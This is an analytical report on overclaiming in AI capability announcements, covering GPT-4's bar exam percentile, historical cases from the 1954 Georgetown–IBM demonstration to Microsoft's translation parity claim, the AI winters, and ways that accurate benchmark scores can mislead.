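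OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, reports that the model passed a mock Uniform Bar Exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Most states use this exam in some form. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two practical writing tasks. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe how they ran the test. They gave the model 297 points (OpenAI reported 298), and the pass mark is between 260 and 273, depending on the state. Two of the four researchers worked for Casetext, which was selling a legal assistant built on GPT-4.

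The score was much better supported than the percentile. OpenAI's technical report put 298 points at about the 90th percentile and described its percentiles as conservative. But *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the report gave no source for this percentile, although it explained most of the others. The best clue was a footnote in the testers' draft paper, which described the score as "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from one recent exam. The wording had become firmer before any journalist repeated it, with "around the top 10%" in the abstract of OpenAI's report and "in the top 10%" in the main text.

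#### Coding the claim chain

The test itself supports level 1 for scope (one exam), level 2 for comparator (ordinary candidates) and level 1 for readiness (a simulation). Novelty doesn't apply, since the exam has known answers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted only that GPT-4 could pass a bar exam. Fortune's *OpenAI releases GPT-4* (2023) quoted his warning that the model was "still flawed, still limited". The story attributed the claim of "top-level scores" to OpenAI and noted that GPT-4 still invented facts.

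Casetext was less restrained, saying in its press release that the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam" (Ambrogi, 2023, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again*). Pablo Arredondo, a Casetext co-founder and one of the four testers, said that GPT-4's abilities heralded "a new age in the practice of law". His statement is a forecast, so it gets no score.

Katz's university put out a press release the next day. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) describes the result as proof that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". It adds that GPT-4 scored 75% on the bar exam, which put it in the 90th percentile. This mixes up two results. GPT-4 answered 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but the percentile was for the whole exam.

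The legal press stayed closer to the draft paper, as in ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. A Forbes contributor's headline called the candidates lawyers (Koetsier, *GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar*), though the story itself referred to people who take the bar to become lawyers. The piece gets a comparator score of 3 under the rule that the strongest wording counts, though one could argue for a 2, since people still trying to pass the bar aren't lawyers yet.

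Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* states that GPT-4 scored higher than 90% of everyone who has taken the test, and that its score "would have comfortably qualified it to practice law". Human candidates normally also need a law degree, and often have to pass a separate ethics exam.

The claim also appeared in an official 2023 report on the federal courts, in which US Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that AI "apparently" could "even pass the bar exam" (quoted in Butterick, *Roberts on AI and the judiciary*).

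| Link in the chain | Scope | Comparator | Readiness | Above the evidence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| OpenAI's announcement | 1 | 2 | 1 | nothing |
| Altman's post | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Fortune | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Casetext's press release | 2 | 0 | 0 | scope |
| Illinois Tech's press release | 2 | 2 | 0 | scope |
| ABA Journal | 1 | 2 | 0 | nothing |
| Koetsier's headline | 1 | 3 | 0 | comparator |
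| Guinness World Records | 2 | 2 | 3 | scope, readiness |
| Roberts's report | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

OpenAI's announcement doesn't exceed the evidence on any scale, though the percentile it reported counts as an overclaim because the technical report gave no source for it. Most of the overstatement came from a university, a company with a product to sell and a record book. It didn't grow steadily as the claim was repeated, since Roberts claimed less than OpenAI had.

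The protocol has no way to score an omission, so the scales miss something that readers might have wanted to know. Every link scores 0 for autonomy because none describes how much help GPT-4 had. The researchers split the essay questions into parts, lightly reworded them and gave them to the model one at a time. This may not have mattered much, but most people would assume that the model sat the exam as a human does.

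#### The re-evaluation

According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking was based on the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. February is a bad month for this comparison because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. On a chart for a July exam, GPT-4's score was only at about the 68th percentile.

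About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeaters, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time takers. The examiners don't publish the distribution of scores for this group, so Martínez assumed a bell curve with the official average of 287.6 and calculated the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. By this estimate, about 62% of first-time takers would score below GPT-4.

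The comparison with people who passed leaves out everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-time takers score below it, so GPT-4 beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45% of the rest. The abstracts of the published paper and an earlier version, Martínez (2023), both give the 48th percentile for this group, but the results section gives the 45th, which matches this calculation.

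| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The essay figure, 15th percentile, is the least certain in the table. Martínez had to assume that everyone with a weak essay score failed the exam, though some would have made up for it on the multiple-choice questions, so the true figure is probably a little higher. Still, GPT-4 was clearly worse at the written half, which is closer to lawyers' daily work.

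Even the lower percentiles may overstate the model's ability relative to people. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports an interview-style talk in which Martínez compared the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. People who only need to pass have little reason to train for a faster time, so their scores may understate what they could do.

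Martínez recalculated the percentiles and also repeated the multiple-choice test. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the original team's 75.7%. It got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with a carefully written prompt that included worked examples. Among first-time takers, those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this part of the exam. Someone who had tried only the bare prompt might have wrongly accused OpenAI of inflating the score.

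The essay marks are harder to trust. Two of the original researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, graded GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. They did not report using an official rubric or having training as bar examiners, and they knew the answers were GPT-4's. Colleagues who looked at samples gave marks at least as high, but they didn't follow the official procedure either. If GPT-4's score on the written half were nine points too high, correcting it would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time takers on that half.

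None of this casts much doubt on the claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, since it could have scored 28 points lower and still passed in most states. But *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the exam questions weren't in the training data.

So the capability holds up under re-evaluation, but the percentile doesn't, at least if "test takers" means the people who usually take the exam. February candidates are test takers too, and OpenAI could have avoided most of the trouble by saying it meant them.

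#### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called the figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Law students seemed to have learned less during the pandemic, so GPT-4 might have ranked higher among more recent candidates.

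The pandemic argument doesn't justify the figure. It applies as much to a pre-pandemic July chart as to a February one, so it doesn't explain why February was the right choice. The effect would also have to be very large. With the spread in Martínez's estimates, a score of 298 would reach the 90th percentile among first-time takers only if their average were about 253, which is a fail in every state that uses the exam. But the researchers themselves report that about four in five candidates pass on their first attempt.

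The point about essays is more serious, because marking them took some judgement and the researchers say they tried to be strict. Trained examiners could settle it by marking a mix of GPT-4's answers and human ones without knowing which were which.

Katz and Bommarito also said that the final version of their paper would correct public misunderstandings. Its abstract reports a comfortable pass with 297 points but gives no percentile. The paper recommends that people keep checking the model's legal work, but ends by declaring that the "long-awaited legal force multiplier is finally here". This is another reason to take a baseline from a paper's methods and results rather than its conclusion.

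Martínez posted the first version of the re-evaluation two months after GPT-4's launch, but the journal version didn't appear until March 2024. Coders looking for corrections within a year of the launch would have found the draft but narrowly missed the published paper. News coverage of the correction could also mislead. Live Science's headline, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, was fair about the percentile, but anyone who read only the headline might not have realised that GPT-4 still passed easily.

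#### Later models

Whichever percentile one accepts, it is a poor guide to what AI can do in law now. Katz and colleagues described their test as the lower end of what was possible because they used minimal prompting. Current models are several generations newer and almost certainly do better on the same exam.

Researchers have since used other legal tests. *LEXam* (2025) is a benchmark of legal reasoning built from 340 law exams, so one unusual exam or group of candidates is much less likely to distort the result. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* returns to the multiple-choice part of the bar exam to study how further training can improve Meta's Llama models. A high score on either would still support only a level 1 claim about scope.

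## What did famous AI announcements from 1954 to 2018 claim, and what followed?

In January 1954, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, a computer that translated Russian made the front page of the New York Times. This section covers that announcement and six later ones, ending with a 2018 claim about translation. Two of the seven, both about board games, held up. The seven are too famous to be a representative sample, but they show how the wording of a claim can get stronger on its way to the public and what happens in the years afterwards.

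### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, the head of Georgetown University's language institute, had proposed the project to IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, John Hutchins reconstructs the sentences and works through the program step by step.

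The dictionary had 250 entries, some of them whole words and others stems or endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, along with number codes that the program used to choose between them. For example, the stem *ugl-* can belong to the Russian word for "coal" or the word for "angle". Its code made the program check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* carried a code for the second equivalent, so *ugla* came out as "angle", while *uglya* came out as "coal". The program had six such rules, for choosing between two meanings, swapping the order of two words, and adding or dropping a word. The rules used only neighbouring items, and the program did not classify words as nouns or verbs.

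The dictionary contained only the words needed for the chosen sentences. Most of these were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "TNT is produced from coal". None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Hutchins thinks that a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate many more chemistry sentences of the same form. But the team had written codes specially for the dozen or so sentences on general topics. Newspapers liked these best, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

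The program produced the translations by following its rules, so this wasn't a fraud. But a reader who saw a smooth English sentence about international understanding would naturally assume the machine could translate the next sentence too, and it almost certainly couldn't.

IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) opens by announcing that an electronic "brain" had translated Russian into English for the first time. It calls the result "an unqualified success" and quotes Dostert as saying the experiment had "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. Dostert added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, but he predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages.

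IBM also disclosed nearly everything a sceptic would have wanted to know, and a journalist who read the whole release could have worked out what was wrong with its opening. Further down, IBM gave the 250 words and the six rules, called the demonstration a "scientific sample" and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. It also explained that the linguists wrote the Russian sentences first and then the instructions that would produce the right English.

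Many newspapers reprinted the release. The Jamestown Post-Journal's *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954) copied its opening almost word for word, as did *Electronic Translation* (1954) in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, a scientific periodical. Other articles went further. Plumb's *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954), in the New York Times, reported the 250-word vocabulary but said there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words or languages. Chemical and Engineering News' *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) said that "Russian scientific works are being translated to English", when the machine had translated a few dozen made-up sentences.

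*Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954) reported in the Christian Science Monitor that IBM's machine translated at about two and a half lines a second. The error can be traced to IBM's press release, where the company boasted that the machine printed its translations at that speed. This was just the speed of the printer, which could manage 150 lines a minute. Translating took six or seven seconds per sentence, as IBM explained later in the release. If each sentence filled one line, the reported speed was at least fifteen times too high.

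Some of the press was more careful. According to Hutchins, all the reports mentioned how limited the experiment was, and a week later the Christian Science Monitor pointed out in an editorial that a language has several hundred thousand words. But the forecast still spread. *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, an index of the coverage, lists the headline "Electronic translations possible in five years" from Toronto's Globe and Mail.

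The demonstration won Dostert funding from the Central Intelligence Agency, which gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and later nearly $1.5 million more. Research groups started up elsewhere in the United States and in Europe, and Soviet researchers who had read about the demonstration built their own system. The new Georgetown team studied the 1954 program for a few months and decided not to build on it. The machine Dostert had promised within five years had not been built by 1959.

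### What the ALPAC report said

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. It advised the three agencies that had funded most machine translation research: the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, has a reputation for ending machine translation in America. More of the report's main text is about the market for human translators than about broken promises, though people often remember it as a verdict on those promises.

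The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. About 500 people were registered with the US Employment Service for translation work in Washington, where the service had no requests for a full-time translator. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, compared with about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend so much to mechanise a badly paid trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

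The machines didn't save money either. The Air Force's computer translations, which human editors corrected, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The government's cheapest service charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. English translations usually have more words than the Russian, but even if 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, the price would be only about $21. The Air Force system also took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the cheapest service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

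The machine translations were also poor. In a study the committee cited, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article. One system, essentially the later Georgetown system, translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

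ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it didn't say that machine translation was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day. It also wanted the government to keep funding research on language and computers as a science, and Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year.

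The committee referred to the 1954 demonstration in one place, where it set eleven of the demonstration's sentences beside the new samples and observed that the old ones were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison a major flaw, because the later programs had to translate a real article they hadn't seen, while the first had to translate only sentences chosen for it. The 1954 claim therefore hurt machine translation by raising hopes that research couldn't meet, and later by making real progress look like decline.

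Still, the committee could have reached the same conclusion without that page, because its figures on cost, speed and the supply of translators didn't depend on what anyone had promised in 1954.

The ALPAC report also gets credit or blame for cuts that came before it. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. A few others survived the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. Enthusiasm had already faded by the time the report was published. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, remarked that "the bloom is now off the rose" and found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation.

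The committee was right about the machines of 1966, but it considered only translation from Russian for American officials and scientists, and Hutchins faults it for ignoring business. One of its four sample translations came from a prototype by Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project. Toma's next system, Systran, produced rough translations, but the US Air Force began using it in 1970 and the European Commission adopted it a few years later.

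### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The perceptron was an early neural network, a machine that learned by strengthening or weakening connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, invented it, and the US Navy paid for much of the work. In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Navy showed the press in Washington a simulation of it on an IBM computer, because the machine hadn't been built yet. After about fifty trials the program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

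The next day the New York Times called it "the embryo of an electronic computer" that the Navy expected would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", as quoted in *The machine that learned too early* (2026). In the same article, Rosenblatt said only that such machines were possible "in principle", but people remember the Navy's stronger claim. Five days later, a second Times headline read "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

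Researchers as well as reporters made exaggerated claims. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". In the opening paragraph, he promised a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

The results that follow are much more modest. Rosenblatt calculated how well a perceptron would tell squares from circles after an experimenter had shown it 100 of each and forced the right response every time. With 100 units on each side of the decision, it should be right 92% of the time for shapes it had already seen and 85% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. With unlimited training, both figures would approach 88.7%. Rosenblatt reported that simulations had confirmed the main predictions. But when left to sort shapes by itself, this version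 ended up giving the same answer to everything. The article therefore contradicts its own first paragraph, at least for the version with published figures.

A physical perceptron followed, with 400 light sensors and 512 units behind them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programming computers with explicit symbols and rules, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines couldn't do. They proved, for example, that a simple perceptron can't tell whether a drawing is in one piece unless some of its units receive input from a large part of the picture.

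The usual account, which Triple Ampersand (2020) sets out and questions, is that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* caused an "AI winter" of about fifteen years. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the dispute, argues that the supposed refutation of neural networks became official history because it helped legitimise the rival approach. Papert later conceded part of this. People had read the book as proving more than it did, and in *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert) he compares himself and Minsky to the huntsman in *Snow White*, who brings back a pig's heart as proof that the princess is dead.

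The Navy doesn't seem to have felt cheated. It was still the main sponsor of Rosenblatt's later research programme, which began in 1959, when Cornell University reported on the programme some years after 1965. Neural networks with more layers came back in the 1980s, and networks developed from them can now recognise images and produce speech and text. These later successes don't make the 1958 announcement accurate, because a simulation that could tell left from right was no evidence for its claims. But someone who dismissed the whole idea as hype in 1969 would have been badly wrong.

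### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Newsweek had advertised the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM was more restrained and said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, although it did by most textbook definitions.

Kasparov suspected that a human had helped the machine in the second game and asked for a rematch. IBM declined and retired the computer, so nobody outside the company ever re-evaluated Deep Blue. A lead of one point in six games is thin evidence that a player is stronger, particularly as Kasparov had won their match the year before by 4 to 2. IBM had shown that its computer could beat the champion in a match, and it claimed little more. Other programs soon removed any doubt that computers could be stronger than the best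 human players. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the then champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2 without losing a game.

The board game Go was harder, because it has far more possible moves. In January 2016 Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. The researchers said experts had thought this was at least ten years away. The company had already arranged a public match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, which AlphaGo won in March by four games to one. In 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none.

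Other groups then used the published methods to build strong Go programs, so AlphaGo's result was better confirmed than Deep Blue's. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found strategies that reliably beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, and an amateur learned to use one of them without a computer's help. AlphaGo's wins showed that it could beat the best humans playing normally, but they don't imply that programs of its kind never blunder.

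### Watson, from quiz show to cancer

IBM's next famous machine was Watson, a question-answering system. In February 2011 it won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for two of the show's greatest champions. The result was public and the rules were clear, but Watson's score reflects its extreme speed on the buzzer as well as its knowledge.

The trouble began when IBM moved Watson from quiz questions to medicine, a plan it announced the day after the final. In October 2013 IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that the hospital was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer", starting with leukaemia. The Washington Post ran a feature in 2015 headed "Watson's next feat? Taking on cancer".

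MD Anderson's system never reached routine care. University auditors found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the project before putting it on hold. They examined contracts and payments, and said they were not judging whether the system worked. People who cited the audit as proof that the system didn't work often omitted that caveat.

A separate product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals in several countries. In an Indian study of 638 breast cancer cases, its recommendations agreed with those of the hospital's specialists 93% of the time. Agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients do better, and many common cases have a standard treatment that any specialist would choose. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and training on a small number of invented patients. In 2022 IBM agreed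 to sell most of its Watson health business.

The quiz result was sound but nearly irrelevant to cancer care. A quiz question has one short answer that is already known, whereas a cancer patient has a messy record, and two good doctors may disagree about what to do next.

### Eugene Goostman and the Turing test

On 7 June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, took part in a contest organised by the University of Reading at the Royal Society in London. After five-minute typed conversations, ten of the thirty judges took it for a human. The university announced that a "supercomputer" had passed the Turing test for the first time, though Eugene was an ordinary chatbot program. The BBC's headline called this a "world first".

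The supposed pass mark of 30% came from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by about 2000 computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. Turing was forecasting progress, not proposing a standard for intelligence. Even if 30% is accepted as the pass mark, fooling ten of thirty judges gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 50%, so the result can't show that the chatbot's true rate was above 30%.

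Much of the chatbot's success came from its persona, since judges will forgive a foreign child for bad English and odd gaps in knowledge. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't choose right now.

Eleven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a stricter test, in which each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to decide which was which. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. A different system had therefore reached the milestone that Reading announced, and the evidence for it was much better.

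### Microsoft's human parity claim

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its researchers had matched human performance in translating news from Chinese to English. TechCrunch called it a breakthrough. Bilingual raters scored human and machine translations of sentences from a standard set of about 2,000, without knowing which were which. The researchers defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores. Their system met that definition, but they cautioned that translation was far from solved.

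Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, re-evaluated Microsoft's translations, this time using professional translators as judges and showing them whole articles as well as single sentences.

| Professional translators preferred | The machine | The human | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 52% | 11% |
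| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 50% | 29% |

When the judges rated the accuracy of single sentences, the machine's lead was not statistically significant, so the parity result held. It did not hold when they could read the whole article. A program that translates each sentence separately may render the same name in two different ways, which a judge who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice. The professionals found the human versions more fluent even in single sentences, so part of the difference came from who was judging.

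Microsoft had reported its test accurately, but its headline was about news, which people read in articles. This overclaim was much smaller than Georgetown's, and the technology was already useful to millions of people.

### How the seven announcements score

The table applies the five scales proposed above, from 0 (no claim) to 3 (strongest). The first number in each cell is the score for the announcement's opening, and the second is the score that the evidence at the time supported. For Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the scores are for the central claim, that the program had won its match. Novelty is 0 throughout because none of the seven announcements claimed that a machine had discovered anything. No second coder has checked these scores, and some are debatable.

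| Announcement | Scope | Comparator | Autonomy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM, 1954 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Perceptron (Rosenblatt's article), 1958 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Watson at MD Anderson, 2013 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
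| Microsoft translation, 2018 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |

The most common problem is scope. Four of the seven announcements extended a result on selected material to a whole field or more. The Eugene Goostman announcement is not counted among these four, but only because the Turing test is formally a single test. Many readers take passing it to mean that a machine can think.

The announcements about the two game-playing programs made the boldest comparisons in the table without overclaiming. Unlike most uses of AI, a match has fixed rules, a named opponent and a result that anyone can check. Watson had these advantages when it competed on television, but not when it was used in hospitals.

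### Did overclaiming cause the "AI winters"?

The evidence supports a weaker version of the familiar story about AI winters, which are periods when funding and interest in AI collapse. In that story, researchers promised too much and sponsors stopped funding them after finding out, first in the late 1960s and 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s.

Inflated hopes help explain why machine translation had funding to lose. Hutchins writes that American agencies accepted optimistic predictions far too uncritically, and that the inevitable disappointment led them to set up ALPAC. But the committee advised against further spending mostly because of cost and need. It admitted that its attitude might have been different if there had been a desperate shortage of Russian translators, so the same clumsy programs might then have kept their funding.

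Broken promises played a larger part in the British case. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field, and published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, in 1973. Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain. He criticized the work on robots and general problem-solving that was supposed to connect the two. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

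Lighthill also had a technical objection, the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to examine after five steps and ten billion after ten, so success on a toy problem is weak evidence of success on a realistic one. This was a good objection to many programs of the time. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that Lighthill had sorted everything into automation or brain science and so left out the field's real subject, the study of intelligence in its own right. British funding shrank to a few universities. The promises seem to have done real damage here, though a field that had promised less and delivered the same might not have impressed Lighthill either.

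In the United States, funding also came under pressure because Congress barred the military in 1969 from paying for research without a direct link to a military function. This affected basic research of every kind. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023) that AI as a whole kept growing in the 1970s. Some laboratories lost money, but membership of the field's main professional group rose and AI became an established part of computer science. Haigh's argument seems right for the United States but is harder to accept for Britain. It also fits the perceptron's history, since Rosenblatt kept the Navy's support for years after the most extravagant press coverage of the period.

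Luke Muehlhauser reviewed early predictions in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) and judged that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. A few confident founders made wild forecasts, but they didn't represent the whole field. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, for example, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; Deep Blue achieved this 39 years after the prediction. Muehlhauser also found that the second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mainly about commercial "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, rather than about machines as intelligent as people. The slump that followed largely involved products that sold badly or cost too much to maintain.

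According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term, partly because the earlier optimism had turned out so badly. This effect of the early hype may have lasted longer than the funding cuts.

A conspicuous failure doesn't always cause an AI winter. The worst news about Watson came out in 2017 and 2018, after years of advertising made it perhaps the best-known AI system in the world. Investment in AI kept rising because other systems were visibly working by then.

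## How can a true benchmark score give a false impression?

A benchmark score can be accurate and still mislead, as Microsoft's translation result did. After examining several launch announcements, Chan concluded in 2024 that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct", while headline claims are often misleading. Companies can make their models look better than they are without committing outright fraud, which is rare.

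### Old rivals and unequal conditions

The GPT-4 scores in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus were correct but a year old. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-4 had scored 67%, against 84.9% for Opus. Anthropic added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan read the researchers' code and found that they had tested the newer GPT-4 Turbo, using ordinary prompts.

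An outdated comparison doesn't always matter. On MMLU, the original GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4 Turbo 86.5%, so Opus's 86.8% looks much the same against either. Chan didn't think it unreasonable of Anthropic to use the figures OpenAI had published. The choice of human comparison group can also make a model look better, as it did when GPT-4's bar exam percentile was based on February candidates.

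A true score can mislead when the models being compared were prompted differently. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU with step-by-step reasoning, 1.9 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Under the conditions used for the other models, it scored 87.2%, only 0.4 points ahead. OpenAI's caption disclosed the step-by-step prompting but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it.

Elicitation can matter far more for newer models, which work with tools. In September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, got 99.9% when it gave the model a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use). With the standard harness, Astra scored 63%.

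Even 63% was well ahead of any other publicly released model. The previous leader, Claude Opus 5, had scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). If that score came from the standard harness, as seems likely, Astra scored about twice as high under equal conditions, rather than the more than three times implied by the headline figure. The lower score is the better measure of Astra's lead, although the higher one better shows what it can do with good tools.

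### Choosing which tests to show

A company can run dozens of benchmarks and announce only some of the results. Anthropic had reported results on ten standard tests for Claude 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement included six of those ten, a different selection from the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but had no proof.

Choosing which tests to report after seeing the results can make one model look much better than an equally good one. Suppose two models each have an even chance of winning any given test, and the tests are independent. The chance that one particular model wins all six tests picked in advance is about 1.6%. The chance that it wins at least six out of ten is about 38%. Its developer could then publish only six of the wins, and every number in the table would be correct.

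Missing answers can also make a true score misleading. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 at its highest reasoning setting in 2025, the model returned answers to 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. It tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the 82% but warns readers not to use it, and ARC Prize kept it off its leaderboard.

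### The best of many attempts

Every test score includes some luck, and publishing only the best of several attempts selects for good luck. If a model's true score is 1,200 but each attempt is equally likely to measure 1,190 or 1,210, a single attempt averages 1,200. With two attempts, the better score is 1,210 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average published score is 0.75 × 1,210 + 0.25 × 1,190 = 1,205. With ten attempts, the average is almost exactly 1,210, even though the model is the same.

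Real errors usually follow a bell curve, at least roughly, so the bias in the best score keeps growing with the number of attempts, but more and more slowly. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of two attempts is on average about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20.

Meta tested 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores and adjusts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their matchups. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified the 27 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by collecting matchups from the site. Meta tested another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images,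 for a total of 43. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard, and the academic laboratories tested none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of models they chose not to release.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers scored between them. The team also entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

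LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so nothing suggests that the site measured either of them wrongly. This is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from error within those margins.

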